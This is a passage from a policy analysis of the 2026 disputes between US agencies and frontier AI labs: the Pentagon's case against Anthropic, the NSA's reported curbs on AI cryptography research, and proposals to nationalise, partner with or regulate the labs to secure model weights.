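Lin's finding about access also doesn't resolve all of the department's worry. Anthropic can't alter a delivered model, but it trains the next one and could, without meaning any harm, train it to refuse more military tasks. The department tests each new version before using it and would probably notice a broad change, but perhaps not a refusal that appears only in rare situations. Every laboratory's models carry this risk, so it is a better reason to test models and use several suppliers than to exclude one company.

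Anthropic says in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands for now, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

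### Could the act compel a different Claude?

Neither court had to decide what the Defense Production Act allows, because the government never used it against Anthropic. Some experts told the AP in February that doing so would be unprecedented. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argued that whether the government could legally use the act this way depends on exactly what it demands, and that the act's ambiguities help both sides.

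An order to serve the military before other customers would be the easiest to defend. The act covers services and technical information as well as physical goods, so Anthropic couldn't safely rely on the argument that software isn't a material.

It is less clear whether the government could demand the same model without the two restrictions. The act lets a president require a company to accept a contract, and a contract consists of terms. If a supplier could add any condition, it could make the priority power useless. But the act's central purpose is to decide whose order comes first, and the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". No court has decided whether limits on use count as terms of sale. Anthropic's regular terms are also harder to identify because it had given the Pentagon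 looser terms than its commercial customers. The Commerce Department could also rewrite its rules.

The government's case would be weakest if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude. A supplier may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a version of Claude without its trained refusals would arguably be a new product. Supporters of such an order could reply that manufacturers often adapt products for the military, though most of them agreed to do so, and that the act's definition of services includes development work. Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what a model will and won't write, a question courts have barely begun to consider.

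The department may not have needed to win that last argument. It objected to two contract clauses, which an order about terms alone would have removed. But Claude might still have refused some tasks because of its training, in which case the department would again have had to demand a different model.

Hegseth had also weakened the case for using the act at all by telling Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers. If the department did, it is hard to see why national defence required compelling Anthropic. A court might still defer to the president's judgement, as the D.C. Circuit largely deferred to the department on supply chain risk.

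Another exception in the rules, which may matter more in future, lets a company reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A laboratory that kept an automated researcher entirely in-house, as the SL5 draft envisages, might be able to refuse to sell it to the government.

### The cost of inviting the government in

Much of the government help that SL5 requires would come from the Defense Department. The department includes the NSA, which is the agency best placed to test a laboratory's defences, and the agency that vetted Anthropic for its clearance. A laboratory that wants the best available protection would therefore have to show its weaknesses to a department that buys its models and may try to punish it in a dispute over terms.

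The Cato Institute's Jennifer Huddleston warned that blacklisting Anthropic would signal to many other companies what the government is willing to do to get its way. A laboratory might respond by declining security help or reporting fewer intrusions, either of which would make espionage easier.

Avoiding government work protects a company only partly, because the Defense Production Act applies to any company capable of filling an order, even one that has never held a government contract. A company that stays away does avoid depending on the government's money and clearances, but it then has less help against foreign intelligence services.

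The dispute didn't end all cooperation, evidently because officials thought Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was too useful to give up. In April 2026, while the department was defending its designation in court, Anthropic was briefing officials on the model, which had strong hacking capabilities, and news reports said the NSA had started using it.

The case is also relevant to Aschenbrenner's belief that courts and laws would restrain a government in charge of superintelligence. A court ruled against the government in August, six months after Trump's order, but another court then reached the opposite result under a different law. During an intelligence explosion, judges working at that speed would rule too late to correct most of the decisions Aschenbrenner wanted the government to make.

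Congress could lower the risk by giving the job of protecting laboratories to an agency that doesn't buy their models for war. CISA is the obvious candidate, but it is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which told its staff to block Claude within days of Trump's order, as did agencies across the government. A law barring officials from using security information or withdrawing protection in a contract dispute would help laboratories more than changing the agency.

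## The NSA and the laboratories' cryptography research in 2026

Anthropic was holding back some of its research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and state secrets private, at the NSA's request, according to press reports from December 2026. OpenAI and Google reportedly paused similar work. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which Anthropic was fighting in court at the time over two contract clauses. No other public case has brought an intelligence agency so close to deciding what a frontier laboratory may study, and Aschenbrenner had predicted much more of this kind of involvement for 2026 to 2028.

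### Why the mathematics matters to spies

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the result. Anyone who found one could forge digital signatures and read messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used system that relies on this difficulty. A large enough quantum computer could also break RSA, so in 2024 NIST published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. Many organisations have not yet switched to them.

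A laboratory can find a serious flaw in an encryption system without being able to read anyone's messages. In a hypothetical case, the best known attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and a new method cuts this to 2¹⁰⁰. This would be a major discovery, making the attack about 270 million times easier. But the attack would still take about 10³⁰ steps, more than 10,000 times the 10²⁶ operations that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. The system would remain safe in practice until somebody improved the method again or found far more computing power.

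A method like this is also very hard to keep secret, because it might fit on a few pages. A foreign intelligence service that stole it could apply it to messages recorded years earlier.

### The order of events

*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces how the story came out through a series of press reports. The table lists them alongside the official statements.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
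|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Laboratories tell the government about unexpectedly fast progress | Unnamed sources, though two companies confirm that they reported weaknesses |
| October | Anthropic pauses its cryptography research | One unnamed source |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes to a standstill | Unnamed sources |
| 30 November | The Information reports a pause at OpenAI | Press report |
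| 2 December | The NSA urges a faster move to new encryption | Official documents |
| 3 December | The *New York Times* reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | Press report |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI say their researchers found the weaknesses | Company statement |
| 6 December | Axios and Reuters describe the government's requests and proposed rules | Unnamed sources |
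| 8 December | The NSA says it is not slowing advances | Official statement |

The NSA's notice of 2 December told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The agency said frontier companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read once they could decrypt it (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency was already pressing for the change, with a deadline of 1 January under its existing encryption rules.

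The government seemed unsure how worried people should be. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reported that the NSA warned of "a significant threat" in its notice, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement the same day that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both can be true, because a flaw that nobody can exploit for ten years is no immediate danger to online shoppers but is a significant one to a government that must keep its secrets for thirty. The NSA's phrase also covered the danger from quantum computers, not just the new discoveries. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and likewise saw no immediate threat.

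Three days later Anthropic (2026) published its joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

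The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. It doesn't mention a pause, so the companies seem to have been objecting to something they didn't want to describe.

### What the unnamed sources said

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), by the chief executive of Axios, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, about their progress in cryptography research. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration then asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work and use it to break encryption.

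The Reuters story of the same day, in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two unnamed people. They said the NSA was considering three kinds of rule:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption.

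The NSA had shared these proposals with the companies. Reuters could not find out whether they would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. Anthropic and OpenAI have already said they are doing something like the third proposal, by adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

Reuters' sources said the NSA made the request and all three companies complied, while VandeHei attributed it to the administration and wasn't sure that all of them had paused. Four news organisations reported some kind of pause, but they could have spoken to the same people, so their reports may not be independent. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave the reports some support on the record. He said on a podcast that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide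 how companies conducted it and who saw the results.

The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against* (2026), the agency said its work with the laboratories let them develop technology "at full speed with confidence". But as DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, it did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research. An agency could hold up one branch of mathematics and still believe it wasn't slowing technology in general. So the reply contradicts the headline on VandeHei's article more clearly than the reports of a pause.

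### Would a pause keep the discoveries from China?

A pause prevents the laboratories from creating new secrets that spies could steal. It resembles a narrow version of the halt that Harjas proposed. It does not protect existing findings, which is presumably why the companies also restricted access to them.

It also leaves the models as capable as before. If an unreleased model can find weaknesses in encryption, a thief who stole its weights could repeat the search on other computers, and a clearance rule for human researchers would not affect the thief. Keeping the cryptography findings secret therefore depends on securing the models that produced them, and the laboratories' weight security was probably nearer RAND's SL3 than SL5 in 2026.

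The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the research that Americans were not allowed to do. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is probably right over several years, but the government may not need a monopoly for that long. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027. If most important systems could do the same, a delay of six months or a year would help a lot. It would help less with messages that foreign services have already recorded, since new encryption can't protect those copies.

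Pausing also has disadvantages for defenders. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and others may still find a weakness that Americans have not. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The comparison is rough, because the 90 days refers to models in general and the two months only to cryptography. But if Chinese laboratories were working on the same problems, most of an American lead in this field could disappear during such a pause.

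Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that industry leaders and independent experts insist controls on research would harm national security. A clearance rule would create the same staffing problem that the designers of SL5 already face. American AI companies employ foreign specialists around the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or give the work to Americans. Reuters' other source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to read their own work if it were classified.

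### Reviewing models before release

In a broader claim that has had less attention, VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He named neither the models nor his sources, so outsiders cannot tell whether "rejected" means that officials forbade a release, advised against it or declined to buy the model.

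In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, but the deputy director would not say which companies take part.

The government has publicly restricted access to at least one model. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims as 200 Elite Firms Quietly* describes a Commerce Department shutdown on 12 June that cut about 200 organisations off from Anthropic's Mythos. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the administration had since lifted restrictions on access. Mythos may be one of the models VandeHei meant, but it was the Commerce Department that acted, and selected customers were already using the model.

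VandeHei argued that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models properly, but the agency also has its own interests. It was reportedly using Mythos in April, though Reuters could not immediately verify this (in Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026)). If it can delay a release while it uses the model, a slow review gives it a capability that others lack. Seeing cryptographic findings first would make this conflict of interest worse, because the NSA breaks foreign codes and every unrepaired weakness could help it. In December, however, it warned the public that some encryption needed replacing, without saying which.

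### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) carried the Associated Press account. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Its other members include:

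- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who led its negotiations with Anthropic
- Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The force is supposed to keep America in the lead, protect Americans' interests and consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations. The Associated Press mentions no budget and no power to give companies orders. A week earlier, Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself. The government would have had little reason to seek such an accord if it were preparing to take over the laboratories.

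Putting an intelligence chief in charge of a body meant to consult consumers and churches is still unusual. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice, since Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. This is his inference, but the timing fits, because the force was created in the month Anthropic reportedly paused its research.

It is unclear what the task force has achieved. On 5 December Clayton wrote that cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to national security, but this is not evidence of results, since he could have written it as director of national intelligence without the task force.

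### Scoring Aschenbrenner's forecast

The table compares the parts of Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government-led project with the position on 8 December 2026.

| What he expected | What has happened | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The mood in Washington turns sombre in 2026 or 2027 | The NSA issued an urgent warning, but the president presents AI mainly as a race America is winning | Partly right |
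| The discovery of Chinese spies in laboratories may trigger action | Fear of theft reportedly did, without any publicly known Chinese spy in a laboratory | Partly right |
| Intelligence agencies help to protect the laboratories | The NSA says it is doing so but gives no details | Right, though the extent is unclear |
| The government vets researchers | Clearances are reportedly under consideration, for cryptography only | Unclear |
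| The government is "at the helm" | It consulted on disclosure, and reportedly asked for pauses and held back models | Unclear |
| The leading laboratories merge | They remain separate and compete | Has not happened |
| A core team moves to a secure site | There is no public sign of a move | Has not happened |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars | Companies and investors still pay | Has not happened |
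| A government AGI project is under way by 2027 or 2028 | None exists publicly | Too early to judge |

Aschenbrenner has predicted the government's motives more accurately than its methods. Officials worried about Chinese theft, an intelligence agency got involved, and the companies went along though no law compelled them. He put "voluntarily" in quotation marks, and these pauses may not have been fully voluntary either. Anthropic reportedly stopped its research weeks after an appeals court had upheld the Defense Department's right to label it a supply chain risk. A company in that position might hesitate to refuse a request from one of the department's agencies.

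The requests the NSA reportedly made are far more limited than his Project. They cover one field of research and leave the companies in charge of everything else. His Project would involve a merger, a secure site and trillions in public money, all of which would be hard to hide for long, and nothing suggests that any of them is being prepared.

The cryptography episode is also weaker evidence for his theory than it appears. Code-breaking has been the NSA's business since 1952, and the agency would have taken an interest in these discoveries even if a university mathematician had made them without AI. Altman made a similar point when he called encryption "a little bit of special case". Similar demands about work with no special link to spying, such as the training methods for an automated researcher, would be better evidence.

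The forecast period has two years left. Formal clearance rules for such work, or a large request to Congress for a government research site, would make several rows of the table more favourable to his forecast. If the laboratories resume their cryptography research once most systems have new encryption, the episode will look more like a temporary precaution.

### Secret findings and secret rules

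There are good reasons to keep the discoveries themselves secret. Publishing a method before organisations have replaced their encryption would help every attacker who could use it. Rival researchers would learn where to look even from the name of an affected algorithm, and people are more willing to spend money searching for a solution when they know one exists.

Partial secrecy also creates problems. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve mathematics, another common basis for encryption, and the joint statement doesn't say whether the weaknesses affect it, so investors had to guess. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the government's warning. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. Firms without a briefing had to rely on hints like this to decide how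 much to spend.

Keeping the rules secret is much harder to defend. A foreign spy would learn little from a rule that laboratories must report cryptographic weaknesses to the NSA within a week, or that the agency may delay a model for no more than 60 days. But if a company can't see the rules, it can't tell whether officials are treating it like its competitors. This matters because the same administration recently punished one of those companies, unlawfully in one court's view. Congress can't decide whether the NSA has too much or too little power over the laboratories if most of its members don't know what the agency does. VandeHei, who thinks the government's approach was smart and proactive, still found it unclear why officials keep the heavier regulation hidden.

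Courts have even less chance to step in. A judge can strike down an unlawful order but can't review an informal request unless a company complains, and a company that depends on the NSA for protection may prefer to stay quiet. People do challenge open rules. In the 1990s the government restricted the export of strong encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his code. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the restrictions violated the First Amendment. It later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but by early 2000 the government had loosened the rules. Reuters described the proposed clearances as the strictest American limit on cryptography since those export restrictions.

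The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government order an inventor not to disclose an invention described in a patent application. Each order normally lasts a year unless the government renews it, and the inventor can appeal and seek compensation. The patent office publishes the number of orders in force but not what they cover. A similar law for AI discoveries would let Congress and the public see how often the government used its power, while keeping the mathematics secret. It would also let a laboratory challenge an order in court.

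## Nationalise, partner or regulate: the proposals of 2026

The government reportedly slowed the laboratories' cryptography research through private requests. During 2026 others proposed more formal arrangements, from confiscating the companies to auditing them. Most of these proposals concern accidents, misuse or private power much more than espionage, but each would make it easier or harder for a foreign state to steal a model. Each could also change who pays for the data centres and who decides how to use the models.

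### Confiscating the companies

The most drastic proposal came from Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist. In his October column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs shouldn't control. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout, since France had paid owners huge sums when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing.

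Ackerman worries less about espionage than about a handful of executives controlling a technology that its champions expect to replace many white-collar workers, and that is becoming part of the military and intelligence services. He also cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Ackerman can't tell whether such forecasts are sincere or just help to inflate the companies' value, but he doesn't trust the owners in either case.

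When an AI laboratory's own researchers say its product might kill everyone, a government takeover becomes easier to defend, because people naturally ask why a private company should own such a product. But the same danger is also a reason not to build the product at all, and changing the owner doesn't make a model easier to control.

Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act, but it no longer lets a president seize property. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a new law authorising seizure, but the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes for public use, so a law that gave the owners nothing would almost certainly fail in court.

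Nationalisation would also give the government less than it might expect. It would own the model weights, but a model stays at the frontier for only a few months. Laboratories rent many of their chips from other companies, so the government would have to keep paying the rent or take over those companies too. It also couldn't force the researchers to stay.

Confiscation would scare off the investors who now fund the build-up, and Congress would have to cover whatever customers didn't. A government could afford this at current spending levels. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing, less than a third of the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending when scaled to today's GDP. But if that spending kept growing fourfold a year, a single laboratory would exceed the scaled Manhattan Project figure within a year.

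Government ownership would make some security measures easier. The government could order every laboratory to adopt the same rules at once, which would solve Aschenbrenner's collective-action problem, and it could vet staff against intelligence files. But many researchers hold shares in their employers, and a takeover that made those shares worthless would anger hundreds of employees who know the most valuable training methods.

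### Buying a stake instead

Adam Thierer argued against these proposals in June 2026 in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns companies outright, from "soft" forms such as shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials had reportedly held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or a cut of the profits.

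Thierer rejects both forms. He thinks nobody knows in advance which ideas will work and that competing companies find out by trying them. A government that co-owned AI systems would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and he expects it to choose for political reasons. He would address concerns about AI through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

This argument works well for products, where customers can see which one is better, but less well for security, because customers can't see whether a company has kept its training methods from China. Thierer's own alternative of generally applicable rules could fix that, since those rules could include a security standard for all frontier laboratories.

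Soft nationalisation would do very little to prevent theft, since the government can help with security without owning shares. A stake might even make the government a worse regulator. If it owned half of a $1 trillion company, and blocking the release of a dangerous model cut the company's value by 5 per cent, the Treasury would lose $25 billion on paper. Officials would therefore have a reason to allow the release.

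A company could raise some money for data centres by selling new shares to the government, but private investors have supplied plenty so far. The case for a government stake is stronger if the aim is to share AI's profits with the public.

### A partnership with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) had already proposed a US-led project in which allied governments and private companies would share the costs of frontier training. The partners would first agree on a pilot. If it went well, they would invest more and then incorporate the remaining Western projects. Finally, they would seek agreements with adversaries.

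The partners have much of what the United States lacks. The Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and South Korea and Japan supply other parts of the chain. Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of cheap electricity. Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is unlikely, partly because buying the big technology companies at market prices would cost trillions.

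All the clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect the buildings and networks and vet the staff. Belfield expects the American government to make the final decisions after consulting the others. He compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs but get limited access.

He ranked this partnership against private companies and a purely national project, with 1 as the best score.

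| Quality | Private companies | National project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and they can't show how large the differences are. Someone who cared only about theft would choose the national project, although Belfield thinks it is the most likely to start a conflict or damage democracy.

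The case of Klaus Fuchs, whom the Americans accepted on a British clearance, supports Belfield's rule that Americans should vet everyone. But American investigators would still depend on allied agencies for much of their information about a foreign researcher's past.

Belfield argues that an allied project would frighten China less, because an American president would find it hard to persuade several governments to join a secret first strike. The project could also give China edited results of its safety tests. But China might fear it more, because a bloc containing nearly all the world's advanced chipmaking would have a larger lead than the United States alone, and rivals that expect to lose have the most reason to attack.

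The allies' control would depend on a credible threat to leave. That threat would weaken once they had paid for data centres on American soil, although the United States would still need their chips and machines. Belfield notes that the United States has shut out partners before, when it denied Britain and Canada access after the Second World War to the bomb they had helped to build. Allies would be wise to get their rights in writing before paying.

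The financial case has weakened since 2024. Belfield assumed that computing power would continue to drive progress, and thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations might be possible by 2030, after investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. He wrote that major improvements in algorithms would make his scenarios much less compelling. Anthropic has since trained most of its 2026 models with less than a two-thousandth of the computing power of such a run, and companies have paid for their other chips without help from foreign governments.

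### A place to share warnings

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposed a fusion centre for threats involving AI. A fusion centre is an office where several organisations pool their information. American states set up many after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Hersman's main example is the government's shutdown of Mythos in June, which also covered the model's safeguarded version, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the cause was a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its restrictions. The company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman argues that the two sides had no shared facts or standard process and improvised the rules. She expects biology to be harder than hacking, because information about what attackers want is more secret and there is no established channel for sharing it with companies.

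Hersman is mostly concerned with people misusing models, but a fusion centre could help against theft in the same way. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign service is looking for a laboratory employee with debts, while the laboratory has noticed an employee opening unusual files. Neither fact proves much by itself. A fusion centre could also have checked OpenAI's belief that its 2023 intruder had no link to a foreign government.

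A fusion centre would cost little and leave the companies in control of their models, but it would do nothing to get data centres built. It would also need companies to report their weaknesses to a government that had just shut down one company's products. Hersman acknowledges that trust is low and thinks closer contact is the remedy. The centre would need strong security, since a spy could use its files to find out which laboratories were easiest to enter.

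### What Amodei would put into law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. He opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

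Protecting model weights isn't one of the five, although Amodei's speed limit would make it more important. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). A state that stole the model on the first day wouldn't have to wait and, with enough chips, could gain two or three months on the company. That is about as long as the best closed models' lead over China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

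Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier framework published in June, proposed that developers secure their whole development environment against external and internal threats, including well-resourced states. Developers would test their defences regularly, give details to a government agency on request and report distillation attacks. They would also have to report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*.

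Protecting the whole environment should cover research secrets as well as weights. But "secure" could mean RAND's SL2 or SL5. A law would need to name a level, or let an agency choose one, before a laboratory could know how much to spend.

Anthropic's proposals have also varied in strength. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill the company had been showing lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Ackerman objected that regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, which he described as permission to harm up to 50. That description is unfair, because a threshold for one government power doesn't make smaller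 harms legal, but it is reasonable to ask why a company should draft the threshold for its own industry.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations had made the same complaint in a September letter to Senate leaders. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding standards. They pointed out that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were keeping their own security promises.

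### Three bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
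|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main restriction | No binding federal safety standards | A company needs approval before release | Models must meet standards that the government sets |

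Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to protect weights or research methods in any of the three. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but they don't mention theft (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act called for studies of the security of weights and data centres (American Action Forum, *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). Such studies could show how insecure the laboratories are, but they wouldn't oblige the laboratories to improve.

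CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state and international rules for frontier AI and found that nearly all of them require security measures, such as protecting model weights from unauthorised access. A federal law without such a requirement would provide less protection against theft than many of the rules it was meant to improve on.

The SAFE AI Act would still do the most about an automated researcher. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, whereas MONITOR's licence applies at release. A laboratory might never release its automated researcher. Under SAFE, the regulator could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grew or the resources it put into development. It could therefore stop a laboratory from fully automating AI research until it was secure, which is close to the weaker form of Harjas's proposal. Whether it did would depend on whether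 officials counted theft as a safety problem.

Evaluators create a security risk because they add to the number of people with access to unreleased models. Amodei wants them to have access similar to an employee's. Schiff also supported independent monitors in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). A foreign intelligence service that couldn't get its agent hired by a laboratory might try to place the agent in an evaluation body that sends staff to several laboratories. Evaluators would therefore need to be vetted at least as strictly as the employees they work beside.

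*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more promising way to add security. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels and set safeguards for each, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities and health officials do for laboratories that handle germs. The levels would cover the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies could attach a RAND security level to each hazard level, so that a model able to do AI research would need far better protection than a customer service chatbot.

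Belfield suggested that a company that didn't comply with rules of this kind could lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. This penalty would matter more to a laboratory than most fines, and officials can count chips more easily than they can judge security. It would work less well on a developer that could train a good model with 32,000 older chips it already owned.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next, when Democrats will control both houses. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the president signed it in March 2027, the main rules would begin in September 2028, by which time OpenAI expects to have automated researchers.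 The Super Intelligence Force has moved faster, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

Regulation wouldn't pay for data centres or security. A large company could absorb the cost of SL4, but a smaller laboratory might have to stop developing frontier models. Strict rules without public money could therefore reduce the number of frontier laboratories even if nobody intended a merger.

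### Is one project easier to protect?

Supporters of a single project often say it would be easier to secure. Critics reply that everything worth stealing would be in one place, and which side is right depends on what a thief is after.

Suppose three laboratories know the same training method, and China has a 20 per cent chance of stealing it from each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

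1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or about 49 per cent.

A single project would do better if it kept the chance below 49 per cent, even if China attacked it much harder than it had attacked any of the three. It might well manage this with one set of buildings and strict vetting.

The calculation is different for the weights of the best model, because only one of the three laboratories has them. China's chance of stealing them is 20 per cent, and a single project would protect them better only if it kept the chance below that while facing the whole Chinese effort. A single project would also combine the best methods of all three laboratories, so a successful spy would steal more. The 20 per cent figure is invented, and real attempts aren't fully independent, since one compromised supplier could expose every laboratory at once.

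A single project therefore makes more sense for protecting widely shared methods than for protecting the best model. Compulsory standards could provide some of the same benefit without merging the companies, by bringing the weakest laboratory's security closer to that of the strongest. Having several companies would also leave the country with a working alternative if sabotage ruined one model.

### Who would hold the power?

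Ackerman and Thierer both fear concentrated power, but in the hands of different owners. Supporters of public ownership can point out that voters can remove a government but not Sam Altman, who returned within a week when OpenAI's own board dismissed him. A company's leaders also don't have to explain to Congress what they do with a model they keep for internal use.

A single public project would also remove a check on misconduct because, as Forethought argued, no competitor would have both the expertise to recognise it and a motive to expose it. Employees would find it harder to speak up, since someone who left a classified project could go to prison for explaining why in any detail. By contrast, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he was free to say publicly that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives.

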